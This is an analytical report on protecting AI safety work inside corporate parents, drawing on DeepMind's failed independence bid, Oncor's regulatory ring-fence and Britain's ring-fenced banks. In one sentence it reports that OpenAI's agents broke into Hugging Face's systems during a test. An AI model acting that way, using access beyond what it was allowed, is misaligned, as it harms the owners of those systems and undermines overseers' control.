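Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a report in the magazine *1843* based on 25 sources. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, had bargained for two conditions, that Google would not put their technology to military use and that an ethics board would oversee it. *1843* reports that a contract gave this board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

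That was a large concession in principle, because DeepMind existed to build AGI, but Google gave up nothing until AGI existed. The companies also never named the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the board was doing anything. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, describes one meeting of a safety council at SpaceX's headquarters, after which Musk dismissed the council as worthless.

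In 2018, DeepMind lost a smaller safeguard, the panel of outside reviewers it had appointed to oversee its work with British hospitals. The panel closed when Google moved that work into its own health division.

DeepMind's leaders wanted a separate legal structure because, they argued, no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, lists a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups among the options they put to Google. They also looked for outside money. According to Sebastian Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to agree.

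Google replied that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to a news report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. In 2019 DeepMind spent more than £700 million, and nearly all its revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Hoffman's $1 billion would have covered little more than a year of DeepMind's spending at that rate.

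Google called off the talks in April 2021. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. Two years later, alarmed by ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab. Hassabis gained influence inside Google by running the combined lab, but DeepMind was no longer a separate lab that could be protected from Google.

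After selling DeepMind to Google, the founders had little to bargain with. They could threaten to leave, which gives managers some power in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but they would have lost Google's chips and much of DeepMind's research. Unless they found far more outside money, they were asking Google to give up control of DeepMind while continuing to fund it.

Independence might not have achieved what DeepMind's leaders wanted either. Google Brain was building its own large models, and protections for DeepMind would not have applied to them. DeepMind would also have had to raise money as OpenAI does, and face the pressure that brings.

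### The fence around Oncor

Oncor delivers electricity in Texas at state-regulated prices. In 2007 investors bought its parent, TXU, largely with borrowed money and renamed it Energy Future Holdings. The group also owned power plants that sold electricity at market prices and could lose a lot of money. Consumer advocates insisted on protections to keep such losses from reaching Oncor, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. The Public Utility Commission of Texas approved the buyout in its *Order on Rehearing*, subject to a negotiated settlement.

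The ring-fence worked mainly through Oncor's board. Energy Future Holdings owned 80% of Oncor but held only two of its eleven board seats, and a majority of the directors had to be independent. A subsidiary normally sends cash to its parent by paying dividends. Only Oncor's board could decide to pay one, and the independent directors could block it. Outside investors who owned almost 20% of Oncor could also veto dividends and, in some cases, its budgets. For example, if the parent wanted $500 million for its lenders and Oncor needed $300 million of that for new power lines, Oncor's directors could keep the $300 million.

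The parent went bankrupt in April 2014, owing more than $40 billion. Oncor reported that its ring-fenced companies were not part of the case. It kept supplying its customers and invested $6 billion to $7 billion over five years, funding the equity portion from its own earnings.

The next challenge came when NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, agreed to buy Oncor in a deal that valued Oncor at about $18.7 billion. NextEra wanted to end the outside investors' veto and to have the power to appoint and remove most of Oncor's directors. It said it wouldn't complete the purchase if it had to accept either restriction.

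In its *Order* (2017), the Public Utility Commission of Texas refused to let NextEra buy Oncor. NextEra would have had about $45 billion of debt, and Oncor would have had to support about 15% of it. The only customer benefit NextEra had quantified was worth at most $3.2 million a year. A year later the commission accepted a different buyer, which agreed to new commitments and paid $9.5 billion for most of Oncor, according to Law360's *Regulators OK $9.5B Oncor Sale, Capping EFH Bankruptcy*.

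The two rules NextEra objected to must have limited an owner's control in practice, because a company wouldn't normally abandon a purchase of that size over a formality. But Oncor is only one case, and its steady profits made it easier to protect than most divisions.

### Britain's ring-fenced banks

Since 2019, Britain has required its largest banks to separate ordinary banking from investment banking, so that losses in the markets don't cut people off from their deposits. Five groups each have a separate company that takes deposits from households and small businesses: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. These companies can't do most kinds of trading or lend freely to other financial firms.

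The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA Rulebook* (2016) sets out how this company must run itself:

- It must be able to take decisions independently of the rest of its group.
- At least half its board must be independent, and no more than a third may be employees or directors of other companies in the group. Anyone who worked for the group in the previous five years doesn't count as independent.
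- Its chief risk officer can't do the same job elsewhere in the group.
- Its risk managers must have sufficient resources, and these must be identifiable "at all times" as doing that work.

The rule about risk managers is the closest thing in banking to a protected safety budget. It sets no amount, so the regulator must judge what is sufficient. The underlying law, *Part 9B Ring-fencing*, also provides for limits on what the bank can pay the rest of its group. The regulator can fine a bank that breaks the rules and, with the Treasury's consent, can order a group to split up if it undermines the ring-fence.

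Early evidence on ring-fencing is favorable. The *Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review* (Skeoch, 2022) found that it had made retail banks more resilient at about the cost officials had expected, and found no sign that banks were getting around it. The National Law Review reports that the regulator has also judged its own rules on boards, pay and risk to be working well.

Investors seem to agree. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamtu and Thanassoulis, 2026) compares the interest rates that different banks paid the same lenders on the same day for overnight loans backed by British government bonds, so conditions were nearly identical. Banking groups with a ring-fenced bank paid rates 3.5% below the median, or 0.965% when the median was 1%. The ring-fenced bank paid about 10% less, and the rest of the group paid no more than before.

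The saving is tiny. *The Ring-Fencing Bonus* (Thanassoulis, Erten and Neamtu, 2022), an earlier version of the study, put it at less than a hundredth of a percentage point. But the saving grew during the COVID-19 pandemic, as we would expect if lenders thought the fence would hold in a crisis. Lenders could still be wrong, because none of the five groups has failed since the rules began.

Erten and colleagues also found that banks couldn't get the same benefit by voluntarily setting up a separate retail bank. The law requires the ring-fenced bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets of its own. The rest of the group can help it in an emergency but can't count on its help in return. By analogy, outsiders should trust a legally required fence around an AI lab more than one its parent built and could remove.

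Ring-fencing can also shift risk elsewhere. *Side effects of separating retail and investment banking* (Chavaz and Elliott, 2026) found that large banks used their ring-fenced deposits to offer more mortgages, while smaller banks lost customers and turned to riskier mortgages. In the model in *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023), ring-fencing protects the banks inside the fence but can increase the exposure of those outside. A parent with a ring-fenced AI lab might similarly do its riskiest work in another division.

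A government can also loosen its own ring-fencing rules. In 2025, Britain raised the threshold at which banks must ring-fence from £25 billion of deposits to £35 billion. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026) proposes letting ring-fenced banks do some business that the rules now forbid, worth up to 10% of their risk-weighted assets. The Treasury estimates that this could make up to £80 billion of financing available. Some banks have called the ring-fences redundant, but London South East reports that Barclays opposed significant changes. Warwick Business School, where two of Erten's team work, published an article questioning why Britain would dismantle a system known to work.

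### What made the fences hold

Oncor's parent couldn't simply replace directors who refused to send it cash, whereas Google could choose who reviewed DeepMind's work, and by 2021 it had chosen mostly its own executives. Outside directors also need a clear job. Oncor's directors could judge from the company's accounts whether it could spare the money, but an ethics board in charge of AGI had to wait for an invention that nobody could define precisely.

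Limits on moving cash protected Oncor because it earned more than it spent. British rules call a ring-fenced bank "income-dependent" if losing income because of trouble elsewhere in its group would stop it from carrying on its core work. A subsidized AI lab is similarly dependent on its parent's money from the start, so a ban on dividends wouldn't protect it.

A parent could avoid this by paying in advance. The hypothetical lab from the start of this report spends $1.5 billion a year on safety, so three years would cost $4.5 billion. Alphabet could put that sum, about 3.5% of its 2025 operating profit, into a trust. The trust could keep paying researchers after the parent lost interest, but they would still need access to the parent's models. A regulator could also require continued funding. The Public Utility Commission of Texas thought any acceptable buyer of the electric utility Oncor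 would probably have to commit to Oncor's five-year investment plan.

Both ring-fences also had an outside enforcer. The Texas commission held public hearings where cities and large electricity users could object to NextEra's plan. DeepMind's agreement with Google was secret, so the public couldn't have known if either side had broken it.

The penalties were large enough to matter. NextEra lost an $18.7 billion deal, and a British banking group could be broken up. If Google had ignored DeepMind's ethics board, the founders could have resigned or perhaps gone to court, but either would have hurt the founders as well as Google.

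### Three designs for an AI lab

The table compares three ways to protect safety work at an AI lab. All three are inferred from the other industries, since nobody has tested them inside an AI conglomerate.

| Design | Who decides | What it stops the parent from doing | Possible enforcer | Penalty for a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed share of computing power for safety | The lab's managers | Moving chips away from safety work | An outside auditor | None unless a contract or law adds one |
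| Committee that can halt a release | Independent members | Overruling a halt | A regulator or court | A court order or fine, if the power is legally binding |
| Public notice of budget cuts | Headquarters | Cutting in secret | A securities regulator | Lawsuits over false or missing notices |

A parent could meet a fixed safety share by relabeling other work. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of computing power and promises 10% to safety, but uses only 40 units for safety research and testing. It uses another 60 to train its models to refuse certain requests, which it would have to do anyway to sell the models. If the lab counts this training as safety work, it reaches 100 units without running any new experiments. An auditor would find it hard to object, because such training is partly safety work.

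A better rule would count chips toward the safety budget only if the head of safety decides what runs on them and product managers can't overrule that decision. The lab could then relabel product work as safety work only if its product managers gave up control of it. The rule would still fail if the parent appointed a head of safety who did whatever the product managers wanted.

The parent could also shrink the lab's total computing power. If it moved 400 of the lab's 1,000 units to another division, the 10% share would fall from 100 units to 60 without breaking the promise. To prevent this, the share would have to be calculated from all the chips the group uses to develop advanced models. Even then, the promise would help only if the company provided the computing power, which OpenAI failed to do with its 20% pledge.

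A committee with the power to halt a release is the closest equivalent to Oncor's independent directors, provided that the parent can't replace its members at will. But its members may be afraid to use that power. Oncor's directors routinely made decisions about dividends, whereas halting a major AI model would be a rare and very expensive decision based on disputed evidence. Members may also expect their decision to be reversed, as happened at OpenAI in 2023, when pressure from staff and investors brought Sam Altman back as CEO within days of the board firing him.

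Requiring the committee's approval for every major release would help. Saying no would then be a normal part of its work, and a model would stay unreleased if the committee did nothing. Oncor's cash likewise stayed in the company unless its board voted to pay it out. The committee would also need power over training and internal testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

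Independence would also deprive the committee of some expertise, because Britain's five-year rule would exclude the lab's recent employees, who are among the people who know its models best. The remaining members would depend on the lab's staff to tell them about problems, so they would need their own experts and direct access to the models. The safety teams and outside auditors promised under the White House Accord could provide some of this, but only if they answered to the committee rather than the lab's managers.

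Public notice would be the easiest of the three for a parent to accept, because the parent gives up the least. It might have to announce any cut of more than 10% to the safety budget in advance, which would give safety staff, customers and regulators time to object. But a parent can still shrink safety's share of spending without announcing a cut, by freezing the safety budget while the rest of the lab grows. The rule might even encourage freezes, because a parent that can't quietly reverse an increase has a reason not to grant one.

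If the parent had to publish the safety budget every year, along with the lab's total spending, outsiders could see when the safety budget was frozen as well as when it was cut. A founder who controls the votes could still ignore any public criticism. The requirement would be more effective if the figures went first to a committee that could reject the budget, as Oncor's outside investors sometimes could.
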